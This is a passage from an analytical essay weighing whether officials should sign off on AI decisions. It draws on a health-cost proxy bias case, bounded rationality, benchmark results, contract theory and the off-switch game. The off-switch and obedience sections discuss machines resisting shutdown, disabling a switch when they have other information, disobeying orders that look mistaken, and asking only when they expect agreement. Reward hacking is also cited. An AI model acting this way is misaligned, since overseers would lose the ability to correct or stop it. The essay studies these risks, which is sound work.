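Jemielniak's main example of proxy optimisation comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use programs to identify the patients with the greatest medical need, so that they can be given extra help. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes this help as specially trained nurses and additional primary-care visits. One widely used program predicted how much each patient's care would cost instead of their medical need, since cost is easy to measure and sicker patients usually cost more.

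*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this program. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system had spent less on them than on White patients who were just as ill. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

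In an invented example, Ann and Beth have the same four chronic conditions. Ann sees her specialists regularly, and her care will cost $12,000 next year. Beth lives far from a clinic and often goes without treatment, so hers will cost $7,000. The program predicts both costs correctly, but the hospital offers extra help only to patients with predicted costs above $10,000, so Beth gets none.

Comparing the predicted costs with actual costs would reveal nothing wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the model predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the model would have passed a conventional test of validity, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

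A doctor who had to approve each of the program's refusals might have caught Beth's case by reading her medical history and ignoring her score, but would have needed a reason to distrust the score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could result from past undertreatment. Obermeyer and his colleagues found the fault by comparing scores with health across many patients, and later developed a fairer and more accurate version. A statistical method can now do some of this work too. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to show which choice of target produced the least bias.

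The case is good evidence that a program can fail in a way that more computing power wouldn't fix, although it concerns one program at one medical centre. It is much weaker evidence for sign-off, because people found the error by auditing the program's target, which nobody has to do to approve the program's refusal of one patient.

### Could AI end bounded rationality?

In *Artificial intelligence and the end of bounded rationality*, Shick, Johnson and Fan (2023) ask whether AI will let the leaders of organisations make fully rational decisions. They think AI's ability to gather data, analyse it and suggest alternatives "may help close the gap" between bounded and rational choice. This claim is more modest than the title, and they present the article as a way to start a discussion.

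Automation can remove some limits, since a program can check every record when an official with four minutes for each file can't. But with more data on past spending, the program would predict Beth's costs more precisely and still refuse her. Hill (2026) makes the general point in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that AI may relax some constraints but leave others in place, including the choice of objectives and the weighing of evidence.

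Other writers doubt that any machine could avoid bounded rationality. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies the theory to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps. Such an agent also satisfices, and it must decide how much computation, money and human attention to use in making each decision.

Marwala (2018), in *The limit of artificial intelligence*, adds that a program's data are incomplete, its model of the world is always a simplification, and it often can't tell whether it has found the best answer. The search is like looking for the lowest point in a landscape in thick fog. Walking downhill is enough if there is only one valley, but if there are many, you may reach the bottom of one without knowing that the next is deeper. Marwala thinks most practical problems have many valleys. He agrees with Jemielniak that machines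 are bounded but draws nearly the opposite lesson, concluding that they "can be more rational than humans" because better technology keeps extending their limits.

Officials and programs are also subject to an even more general physical limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, so no physical reasoner is unbounded. At room temperature that minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, which is far too small to matter to a benefits office.

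### When a simple rule beats a complex model

Work on ecological rationality, the fit between a decision rule and its environment, has shown that a simple rule can sometimes be more accurate than a complex one while taking less effort, contrary to the common assumption that saving effort reduces accuracy. The gain in accuracy has a statistical explanation.

Suppose a benefits office needs to estimate the average monthly wage of the town's kitchen porters, because many of them have lost their payslips. The true average is £1,100, but the office doesn't know that. It could use the average for all workers in the town, which is £1,000, or it could average the porters' payslips it has. Porters' wages have a standard deviation of £300.

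The town-wide figure is always £100 too low, a consistent error that statisticians call bias. The payslip average has no bias because it would be right on average over many samples, but any one sample may give a figure well above or below the truth. Variance measures this scatter, and here it equals 300² divided by the number of payslips. A method's average squared error is its bias squared plus its variance.

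| Payslips available | Squared error, town-wide figure | Squared error, payslip average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 22,500 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 36 | 10,000 | 2,500 |

The office does better to ignore the payslips if it has fewer than nine. A complex model must estimate many quantities from the same data, so it needs far more data before it outperforms a crude rule.

Change can have a similar effect. Suppose the office collects 36 payslips, and then the porters' average wage falls to £950 while the town-wide figure stays the same. The town-wide figure is now £50 too high, a squared error of 2,500. The payslip average is centred on a wage £150 too high, so its squared error is 150² + 2,500 = 25,000. But change doesn't always favour the simple rule. If the porters' wage had risen to £1,200 instead, the errors would have been 40,000 for the town-wide figure and 12,500 for the payslips.

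Psychologists have studied several rules of this sort. One is "take-the-best", which chooses between two options by comparing them on one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable. An official might use it to decide which of two claims is more likely to contain an error. If only one claimant has changed jobs since the last tax return, the official picks that person's claim and looks no further. If both have, or neither has, the official moves on to the next clue. Another, "tallying", counts the clues in favour of each option and weights them equally.

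The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both rules have predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method, on many data sets, particularly when there were few examples to learn from. Regression estimates a separate weight for each clue, and a small sample makes those weights unreliable. But the early comparisons left out standard machine-learning methods, which later researchers found did just as well as take-the-best. Somebody also has to work out which clues are most reliable before anyone can use take-the-best, and this may take considerable effort.

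### Who should run the simple rule

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has used results like these to argue for human judgement. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) explains the distinction between risk and uncertainty behind his argument. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette, and a statistical model can do the calculations. Under uncertainty they don't, and a simple rule that suits the situation will often do better than such a model. Managers who improved on statistical forecasts in some case studies may have been using rules of this kind, although the rest of the evidence on human involvement in forecasting is discouraging.

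Gigerenzer's best-known example is the airliner that came down on the Hudson River in 2009. The pilots had to judge quickly whether they could glide to a runway. They used a rule related to the one baseball players use to catch fly balls, which relies on the angle of gaze. If a place rises in the windscreen, the plane will fall short of it, so the pilots didn't have to calculate speed, wind or drag.

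The example shows that a bounded person can decide well, but not that a person decides better than a machine, because a machine can follow the same rule. Nearly all the evidence on how well take-the-best performs comes from computer simulations, so a computer was running the rule when it beat regression. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) deliberately uses tallying and similar rules in an AI system, citing Simon's original idea of bounded rationality. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) goes further and has a machine derive models suited to an environment, so researchers needn't design a rule for each task by hand.

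Gigerenzer could reply that the skill lies in choosing a suitable rule, which he regards as a hallmark of an intelligent decision-maker. For example, an official who hears that the town's biggest hotel has closed may realise that last year's wages are no longer a guide. That is a better argument for human sign-off, but it needs evidence that officials notice such changes sooner or more reliably than a program with access to the same news, and the success of simple rules doesn't provide that evidence.

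### How limited machines were in late 2026

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether AI models could be relied on for easy tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, they wrote 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

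The questions come in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model had to answer each variant correctly four times, for sixteen correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% by this measure. Even a model that was right 99% of the time, and whose errors were independent, would pass only about 85% of the groups, since 0.99<sup>16</sup> is roughly 0.85.

People also made mistakes, correctly answering 90.8% of the 136 questions the researchers used to build the groups. They worked without tools, but the researchers had already dropped any question that fewer than three of four people could solve. The best models were therefore more accurate than a typical person on questions chosen because models tend to get them wrong. The researchers didn't ask people to answer the same question four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

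The kinds of mistake matter more for sign-off than the number of mistakes. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In a benefits office, such an error could be one wrong digit from a scanned payslip in a letter that otherwise looks sensible. Some models also gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers changed a crucial detail, which is close to what Jemielniak means by decontextualisation.

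Models also differ in whether they guess or decline when they can't answer a question correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers to discourage guessing. When the test came out, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its "hallucination rate" was 81%, meaning that it guessed instead of declining on 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

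Not all newer models have improved. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A system that reports when it has no answer shows the official which files to open, while a guess in a fluent letter gives no such signal. The choice of model may therefore affect how useful a reviewer can be.

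Machines look far more capable in this year's mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. Kelly and colleagues open their paper with a computer-checked proof of its generalised form and verified progress on the equations of fluid flow. Systems of the same generation can also miscount coffee mugs, but after these results it would be hard to argue that people should have the last word because they reason better in general. A computer can check a proof line by line, though, and there is no such check for whether a woman's rent claim deserves to succeed.

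### Przegalinska's reply

In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska, Jemielniak's colleague at Kozminski University, accepts that his four mechanisms are real. Her main complaint is that he compares actual machines with idealised human organisations. Real organisations also ignore warning signs and pursue bad targets. She cites Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster, which traced how routine and institutional culture kept people at NASA from recognising that something was going wrong. She also cites research on "single-loop learning", in which an organisation corrects its errors without questioning the norms that produced them.

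This objection is strong, because a clerk with a paper form and a compulsory address box might turn the homeless claimant away too. It is fairer to compare the program with the officials an office actually has, who work to quotas and have four minutes per file. Jemielniak could answer that a program repeats its mistake in every office that uses it, whereas clerks vary and one of them may make an exception. But that uniformity can also make a mistake easier to find. Przegalinska notes that formal systems can make patterns of decisions visible in a way that individual discretion doesn't, as happened in the case where cost was used as a measure of need.

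She takes that case as a reason to choose better targets and audit them, not to give up algorithmic help in allocating care. She also disputes Jemielniak's use of Simon, who spent much of his later career on AI and meant bounded rationality to cover both biological and artificial thinking. Simon wasn't defending human intuition against machines. She is right, given what Simon wrote about computers and management.

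She is less convincing when she complains that Jemielniak attacks a "widespread faith" in AI without saying who holds it. Shick and colleagues come fairly close to holding it, though they present it as a possibility. She concludes that well-designed systems can support good judgement and badly designed ones undermine it, which is hard to dispute but doesn't help an office work out which kind it has. She calls the evidence on whether people and algorithms together learn better than people alone "genuinely mixed".

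### What the inference still needs

Even if Jemielniak is right about every limit he describes, the official's rationality is bounded too, so the limits alone don't establish which should have the last word. The argument for sign-off also depends on the premise that the person's errors differ from the machine's and that the person can tell when the mistake is the machine's.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both parts of this premise. They gave people recruited online and AI models 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI system was being deceptive or planning something unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%.

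Let c be the share of the 12.7% on which the reviewer overrides the model, and w the same share of the 15.5%. The change in accuracy, in percentage points, is 12.7c − 15.5w. A reviewer who always overrides has c = w = 1 and lowers accuracy by 2.8 points. One who overrides on half of the first group and a fifth of the second raises it by about 3.3 points. To raise accuracy at all, the reviewer must be more than 1.22 times (15.5/12.7) as likely to override when right as when wrong. A reviewer with perfect judgement about when to override would bring accuracy to 78.0%.

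The claim that people and machines make different errors has fair support. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, against 0.60 between the errors of two models, so a person adds more than a second model would. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models tended to do best on the kinds of question that people found hardest. People did worst on logical deduction, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images.

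The gain from giving a person the last word can be small. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which the model did about 19 points better than people. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out how different a person's errors and a machine's must be when the person doesn't know how good the machine is. They use covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let δ be the lowest covariance the person thinks the machine's estimate might have with the truth, γ the highest covariance between the person's errors and the machine's, and s the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. Giving the machine's estimate some weight is guaranteed to beat ignoring it only if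 γ < δs.

If the person and the machine tend to err in opposite directions, γ is negative and any informative machine will help. If they tend to err in the same direction, the machine may not be guaranteed to help. With δ = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the guarantee requires γ to be below 0.2. For a more accurate person, with s = 0.1, the limit is 0.05. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with a language model's and found that the errors were positively correlated in both data sets, at 0.96 for forecasts of events and 0.22 for predictions of social-science experiments. Their mathematical model describes a person taking advice, but a reviewer who shares the program's errors is no better able to correct them.

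Even if the official and the program make different mistakes, that would not settle who should have the last word. The office could just as well have officials write the drafts and the program check them. Different mistakes are a reason to have two checkers, but giving the person the final decision requires the other part of the premise, that the person can tell when the machine is wrong.

The evidence that a person should therefore have the last word is poor. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of using confidence and similar signals to choose between the human answer and the model's. Even when they picked the method that had done best on the test questions each time, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than if they had always used the answers of whichever was more accurate overall, the person or the model. People who saw the model's suggestions before answering also corrected fewer of its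 errors. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the model alone and concluded that the main obstacle was knowing when to turn to the person. The participants in both studies were paid volunteers, so trained officials might do better on their own files.

An official can sometimes do better than the program without any special talent for sensing a machine's mistakes. The office knows in advance that last year's tax records will mislead the program about people who have just lost their jobs, so the official has good reason to trust a telephone call over the draft. The official has no such warning about the misread payslip, and would have to compare the figure in the letter with the scanned page to find the error.

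## The argument that instructions are always incomplete, so people must keep the right to decide

A program can read every payslip correctly and still refuse someone the office would have wanted to help, because whoever wrote its instructions never thought of a case like hers. Defenders of human control use such cases to make a separate argument, that nobody can say in advance what they will want in every situation, so people must keep the right to decide whatever they left out. A more capable machine doesn't automatically remove this limit, because it lies in the people who write the instructions. Economists worked out most of this reasoning about employees long before anyone applied it to computers.

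### Buying the right to choose later

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared two ways of paying for work. In a sales contract, the buyer pays for one particular task. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, within agreed limits. In MacLeod's (2000) account of the model, in *Complexity and Contract*, the two sides first agree on a wage and a set of permitted tasks. The employer then finds out what each task is worth that day and orders one from the set. A sales contract is the special case in which the set has only one task. A larger set gives the employer more authority, and the worker will usually want a higher wage in return.

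Suppose an employer is equally likely to need typing or reception work each day but won't know which until the morning. The task needed that day is worth £30 to the employer and the other is worth £10. Typing costs the worker £8 in effort and reception costs £12. A third task, cleaning the office at midnight, is always worth £32 to the employer but costs the worker £40. All these numbers are invented.

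| Contract | Average value to employer | Average cost to worker | Gain to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing only | £20 | £8 | £12 |
| Reception only | £20 | £12 | £8 |
| Employer picks typing or reception each morning | £30 | £10 | £20 |
| Employer may also pick midnight cleaning | £32 | £40 | −£8 |

The right to choose later raises the gain from £12 to £20, because the employer always gets the task needed that day. But if the contract also lets the employer order the cleaning, the employer will order it every night, because the wage is fixed and the employer pays nothing extra for the worker's discomfort. Both sides do better if the contract rules the cleaning out. Simon's model therefore supports both giving the employer authority and limiting it.

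*Use and Abuse of Authority* describes an experiment on this trade-off. People in the employer's role strongly preferred employment contracts, but the selfish ones exploited workers when the two sides met only once, and workers became reluctant to sign. A program needs no protection from unpleasant orders, but the claimant might need protection from the office. An office with an unlimited right to overrule its program could use that right to refuse people its staff dislike.

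In Simon's example, the employer and worker could also bargain instead of relying on authority. Suppose the worker has agreed only to type, but in the morning the employer needs reception work. The employer would gain £20 from a switch that costs the worker an extra £4, so they should be able to agree on a price for it. MacLeod shows that if the two sides can always renegotiate before the work starts, the sales contract does as well as any arrangement could. The right to give orders is therefore valuable only when bargaining would be slow, expensive or likely to fail.

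*Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work* (Raith, 2021) traces such failures to private information. The employer doesn't know what the switch costs the worker, the worker doesn't know what it is worth to the employer, and one of them may demand too much. Raith stresses what happens if the two sides fail to agree. With separate sales no work gets done, but under employment the worker does what the employer ordered. In the 2021 model, employment can be worthwhile even if the employer knows no more than the worker about what needs doing. Raith (2023) develops the theory into a refined and more general version of Simon's.

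A program doesn't negotiate pay when its task changes, so this part of the case for authority has little bearing on it. The benefit of waiting for information still applies. An office that learns in March that the town's biggest hotel has closed can make a better rule for kitchen porters than it could have made in January.

### Why the instructions run out

Simon's employer would find it hard to escape the problem by writing a contract that assigns a task for every situation that might arise. The economist Oliver Williamson, who based a theory of why firms exist on this difficulty, argued in 1975 that such contracts fail "principally because of bounded rationality" (quoted in Raith). If nobody can foresee every situation, somebody has to decide what to do in the ones the contract omits, and a firm is partly a way of arranging who that will be.

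MacLeod calculated how quickly writing a complete contract becomes impractical. Suppose a job has k tasks, and the benefit and cost of each task can be either high or low on any given day. Each task then has four possible combinations, so the job has 4<sup>k</sup> possible situations. Five tasks produce 1,024 situations, ten produce about a million and fifteen produce about a billion. If it costs one cent to think about each situation, a complete contract would cost about $10 for five tasks, $10,000 for ten and $10 million for fifteen.

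The number of possible benefit claims grows in the same way. If a claim has ten features that matter, such as household size and type of tenancy, and each can take four values, there are about a million combinations. An official who spent one minute on each would need roughly ten working years, or about ten thousand with fifteen features. As with chess, the number of combinations soon becomes too large for any computer to work through.

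People who write rules avoid the problem by putting many situations under one heading. "Refuse anyone whose income last year was above the threshold" covers every future claimant. MacLeod treats such a contract as complete, because it always prescribes something, but inefficient, because it prescribes the same thing in situations that call for different treatment. Each exception the writers add improves the contract but takes time to think of and write down, so they will sensibly stop while it still gives some wrong answers.

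A program with a broad rule therefore has no visible gap. When an ordinary contract fails to mention a situation, the two sides can at least notice that it gives them no guidance. But the woman who lost her job last week gets a refusal that looks exactly like everyone else's. A right to fill gaps would help her only if it included a right to overrule an answer the program had already given.

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, gives a further reason why instructions are incomplete. Some knowledge arises only when somebody acts in a particular situation, so it doesn't exist when people write the instructions. If that is right, even unlimited drafting time would not complete the rules. This argument supports deciding late and close to the case more than it supports having a person decide, because a program that contacts the claimant before deciding also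 learns things that the people who wrote its rules could not have known.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked who should decide matters that a contract leaves out. The right to decide them is called a residual control right, and in their theory it belongs to the owner. For example, if a lease covers rent and repairs but not the colour of the front door, the landlord, as the owner, chooses the colour.

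Their answer depends on incentives. MacLeod gives the example of a builder who builds a house to order. The contract can fix the completion date but not the quality, because a court couldn't measure it. Suppose, with invented figures, that £6,000 of extra care would make the house worth £10,000 more. If the buyer owns the house throughout and pays a fixed price, the builder gets nothing for the extra care and won't spend the £6,000. If the builder owns the house until it is finished, and the buyer has only the right to match any other offer, the builder can expect a higher price for a better house and will spend the money. Hollywood studios commonly had a similar right to match outside offers to their actors and producers.

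*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) summarises the general rule that the right to decide should go to whichever side's decisions on matters the contract doesn't cover have the greater effect on the value the two produce together. That may be the person who does the work, in which case the simplest solution is to "sell the firm to the agent". The economics of incomplete contracts shows that somebody must hold the right to decide, but not that it should be whoever gave the instructions. Anyone who uses it to defend human authority over machines must also explain why the machine should not hold that right.

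Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare instructing a machine to contracting with a builder. Selling the house to the builder often works because the builder then profits from making good decisions. They argue that the equivalent for a machine is to give it the complete set of human aims to pursue. But if people could write those aims down, their instructions would not have been incomplete in the first place. An office that cannot write complete instructions for a machine therefore cannot use this solution.

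Designers can partly make up for incomplete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a program that labels photographs for a social network. Its designers might reward it for keeping users and avoiding bad publicity as well as for correct labels, so that an offensive label would count against it even if nobody had thought to forbid that label. A benefits office could similarly judge its program by how many of its refusals are overturned on appeal, though it would still not learn about claimants who gave up without appealing.

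### Rewards, vases and unwritten terms

Designers often direct a machine with a reward function, a rule that scores everything the machine might do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. Designers can't think of everything, thinking of more costs money, and nobody knows how to express some aims as a score. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle a group of targets collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such failures are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

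Rewarding the measurable part of a job can reduce the effort that goes into the rest. Economists have shown that a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get less of the teaching that tests don't measure, and might do better to pay a flat salary. A benefits office that rewards its program for speed risks careless handling of unusual claims, and weakening that reward may improve the overall result.

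Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. One day a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't cover vases either walks around it, because customs and laws fill the gap. The worker knows that breaking the vase would anger the employer, that other employers might hear about it, and that a court could make whoever broke it pay.

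They propose building machines that can predict what a community would condemn and avoid doing it, rather than having someone approve each box. The human worker also stepped around the vase without asking permission, and would have answered for the decision later. This weakens the step from "the instructions are incomplete" to "a person must decide", because an office can also cope with incomplete instructions by using a program that fills the gaps sensibly.

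Language models have improved since 2018, and most would now handle the vase correctly. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe harder cases. The boxes may contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, in which case the vase doesn't matter, unless it is sacred and the injured people believe that breaking it would anger the gods. When people can't work out the unwritten term alone, they turn to lawyers and courts. Even a program that fills gaps well would need some recognised body to correct it when the community disagrees about how to fill them.

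### The off-switch game

A right to overrule a machine is useless if the machine stops people from exercising that right. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to do so, because it will fail to achieve the goal once somebody turns it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), Russell and colleagues asked what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their answer is also a precise argument for letting a person decide.

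In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act to a person and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The act is worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's designers built it to produce as much value as it can for the person, but it doesn't know U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game in which chance picks U and only the person sees the result.

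If the robot acts at once, the expected value is E[U], the average of U weighted by the robot's probabilities. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. So the best it can do on its own is the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0).

Now suppose it waits, and the person is perfectly rational. The person allows the act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so the result is worth max(U, 0) whatever U turns out to be. This is never less than U and never less than 0. Its average therefore can't be less than E[U] or less than 0 either, which gives

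E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is at least as good as anything the robot could do alone, and strictly better if the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result that free information never leaves a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here, the robot learns from the person's response whether the act is good.

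Suppose the act's value, U, is +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If the robot waits for a person to decide, the person allows the good act and blocks the bad one, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The robot is right to wait even though it is 90% sure the act is good.

In this game, a robot far better than the person at arithmetic, chess and law would still gain by waiting, provided the person knows something about what people want that the robot doesn't. The argument can therefore hold even if machines improve enough to disprove the claim that people reason better.

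The benefits official is in a weaker position than the person in the game, who sees U, because the official doesn't know whether the claimant's employer really stopped paying her in June. An official who has read everything the program read, and reasons well about it, will still do at least as well on average as the program alone. But an official who has read only the draft may lack information the program used, so that guarantee no longer holds.

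### How often the person may be wrong

Officials also make mistakes with the information they have. Let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong choice, blocking a good act or allowing a bad one. In the example, a good act now goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.9(1 − e) − 0.5e = 0.9 − 1.4e.

This is better than 0.4 if e is less than 0.5/1.4, or about 36%, so a fairly careless reviewer is still worth having when one act in ten does serious harm.

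That tolerance shrinks when harm is rare. If the probability of harm is 0.001 instead of 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.999 − 0.005 = 0.994, and waiting is worth 0.999 − 1.004e. Waiting is then better only if the reviewer is wrong less than about 0.5% of the time. In general, the limit on e is the expected harm divided by the sum of expected harm and expected benefit, so larger harms raise it again.

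| Chance of harm | Size of harm | Value of acting at once | Value of perfect review | Review helps if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 36% |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.499 | 0.999 | 33% |

The middle row counts against sign-off on a reliable system's routine decisions. As the program improves, the reviewer has to improve too, or the review will do more harm than good. Even a perfect reviewer adds only 0.005 in that row, so the review isn't worthwhile if the combined burden of the official's time and the claimant's wait exceeds half a percent of the value of a good decision.

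The calculation assumes that the reviewer makes both kinds of mistake equally often, but real reviewers may not. Let f be the probability of blocking a good act and m the probability of allowing a bad one. In the middle row, review helps if 0.999f + 0.005m is less than 0.005. A reviewer who approves everything (f = 0 and m = 1) still provides no benefit. A reviewer who misses half of the harmful acts helps only if they block fewer than about one good act in 400.

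Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the person's choice has no connection with U, like a lightning strike that happens to cut the power, waiting can't be better than the robot's own best choice. Likewise, a signature adds value only if the official's choice to sign depends on the merits of the decision.

They also studied a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. In their model, the probability that the person allows an act worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational person. With β = 1, the person in the first example would block the good act 27% of the time but would allow the bad one less than 1% of the time. Waiting would be worth about 0.65, compared with 0.4 for acting without asking. With β = 5, the person would allow the bad act 27% of the time, waiting would be worth about 0.36, and the robot should go ahead without asking.

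This model probably overestimates how well office reviewers spot errors. It suits someone who can feel how much is at stake, such as a passenger in a speeding car. On paper, a refusal that will lead to an eviction may look the same as one that won't, and a family having nowhere else to go doesn't make an official more likely to spot a misread payslip.

When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ<sup>2</sup>, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can separate the two sides of the balance. The advantage of waiting is

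Δ = σ<sup>2</sup>E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an act worth U, π′(U) is how steeply this probability rises as the act gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the person responds strongly to the merits. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overrides came at random. Their example of the second term winning is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it ought to do, the toddler has no idea, and nobody should show the toddler a big red off switch.

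Designers can't get around this by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is more willing to wait but produces less value, and that the loss is larger when it has more options. They also acknowledge that their model makes the person the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, consult them, and decide for itself.

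### Should a machine obey orders that look mistaken?

The off-switch game involves one decision. Over many decisions, a machine can learn what someone wants from their orders, and may learn it well enough to recognize a mistaken order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that always follows orders with one that estimates the person's preferences from past orders and does whatever is best by that estimate. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. When the person sometimes errs, a robot that always obeys gives up some value.

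Suppose someone always prefers tea (worth 1) to coffee (worth 0), but asks a kitchen robot for tea on seven mornings out of ten and, half asleep, for coffee on the other three. A robot that always obeys averages 0.7. One that has inferred the preference always brings tea and averages 1, so disobeying the coffee orders gains an average of 0.3 a morning.

But perhaps the person wants coffee after a bad night, and three nights in ten are bad. If the robot does not know how the person slept, the coffee orders look like the same random slips. It again brings tea every morning, but now it averages 0.7, whereas obeying would have averaged 1. The robot cannot detect this shortfall from its own records.

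Milli and colleagues simulated a robot choosing among ten actions for a person whose preferences depended on up to ten features of those actions. A robot whose model lacked some of the features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less damage. It made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

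Instructions can leave out facts that matter to a decision. Suppose a benefits program has fields for income and rent but none for domestic violence, and an official keeps ordering it to grant claims from women who have fled their homes and whose joint household income is above the threshold. The program could treat these orders as errors because its data doesn't include the reason for them. The case for a machine obeying human orders is strongest when its model is missing something, which is also when those orders are most likely to be classified as irrational.

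Milli and colleagues suggest a partial test for this. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether any preferences it can represent would explain each one. If too many orders can't be explained, it infers that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. They conclude that designers should aim in the long run for robots that judge when to follow orders, but should make them err on the side of obedience for now. Their support for human authority is therefore provisional, and depends on how much the robots' models still leave out.

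### A right to intervene or a signature on every letter

In the off-switch game, waiting closely resembles a sign-off, because the robot announces one act and does nothing until the person responds. But the game has only one act, and the robot loses nothing by asking. An office that sends a thousand letters has to consider whether one answer from a person would cover all of them.

If whoever wrote the rule never considered people who have lost their jobs since their last tax return, the same question comes up in every such file. Someone with authority over the rule can answer it once, and the program can apply the answer to everyone. Having a person sign each letter after that adds nothing to that answer. Someone still has to check each file for errors such as a misread payslip, but the argument from incomplete instructions gives no reason for that check, because in those cases the instructions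 were fine and the program failed to follow them.

The argument that instructions are always incomplete supports a right to stop the system, correct its rules or withdraw it. An employer has a similar right. Someone who hires a secretary keeps the right to say that reception matters more than typing today, and can use it without reading each letter before it goes out.

Some gaps do appear in only one file. The woman whose employer went bankrupt, leaving her records with a liquidator, may be the only such claimant that year, and no rule change will come in time for her. Somebody has to notice that her case is unusual. The office could have a person sign every letter, or it could rely on appeals, on a supervisor, or on the program to ask when it is unsure. With any of these alternatives to signing every letter, it would face the separate problem of choosing which cases to review. Hadfield-Menell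 and Hadfield suggest that a machine's willingness to ask might show how well its aims match those of the people in charge. They warn that a machine able to plan strategically could exploit this by asking only when it expected agreement.

The right to intervene also has to apply early enough to be useful. The office may not need to approve a refusal in advance if it can pay a wrongly refused claimant what it owes her a week later, but a right to correct the decision afterwards does little for her if she will have lost her home by then. On this argument, approval before the decision takes effect makes most sense where the result would be hard to undo and the decision can wait. Some decisions can't wait. MacLeod observes that a firefighter has no time to renegotiate the contract during a blaze, and that an employer who is somewhere else can't give orders in time either.

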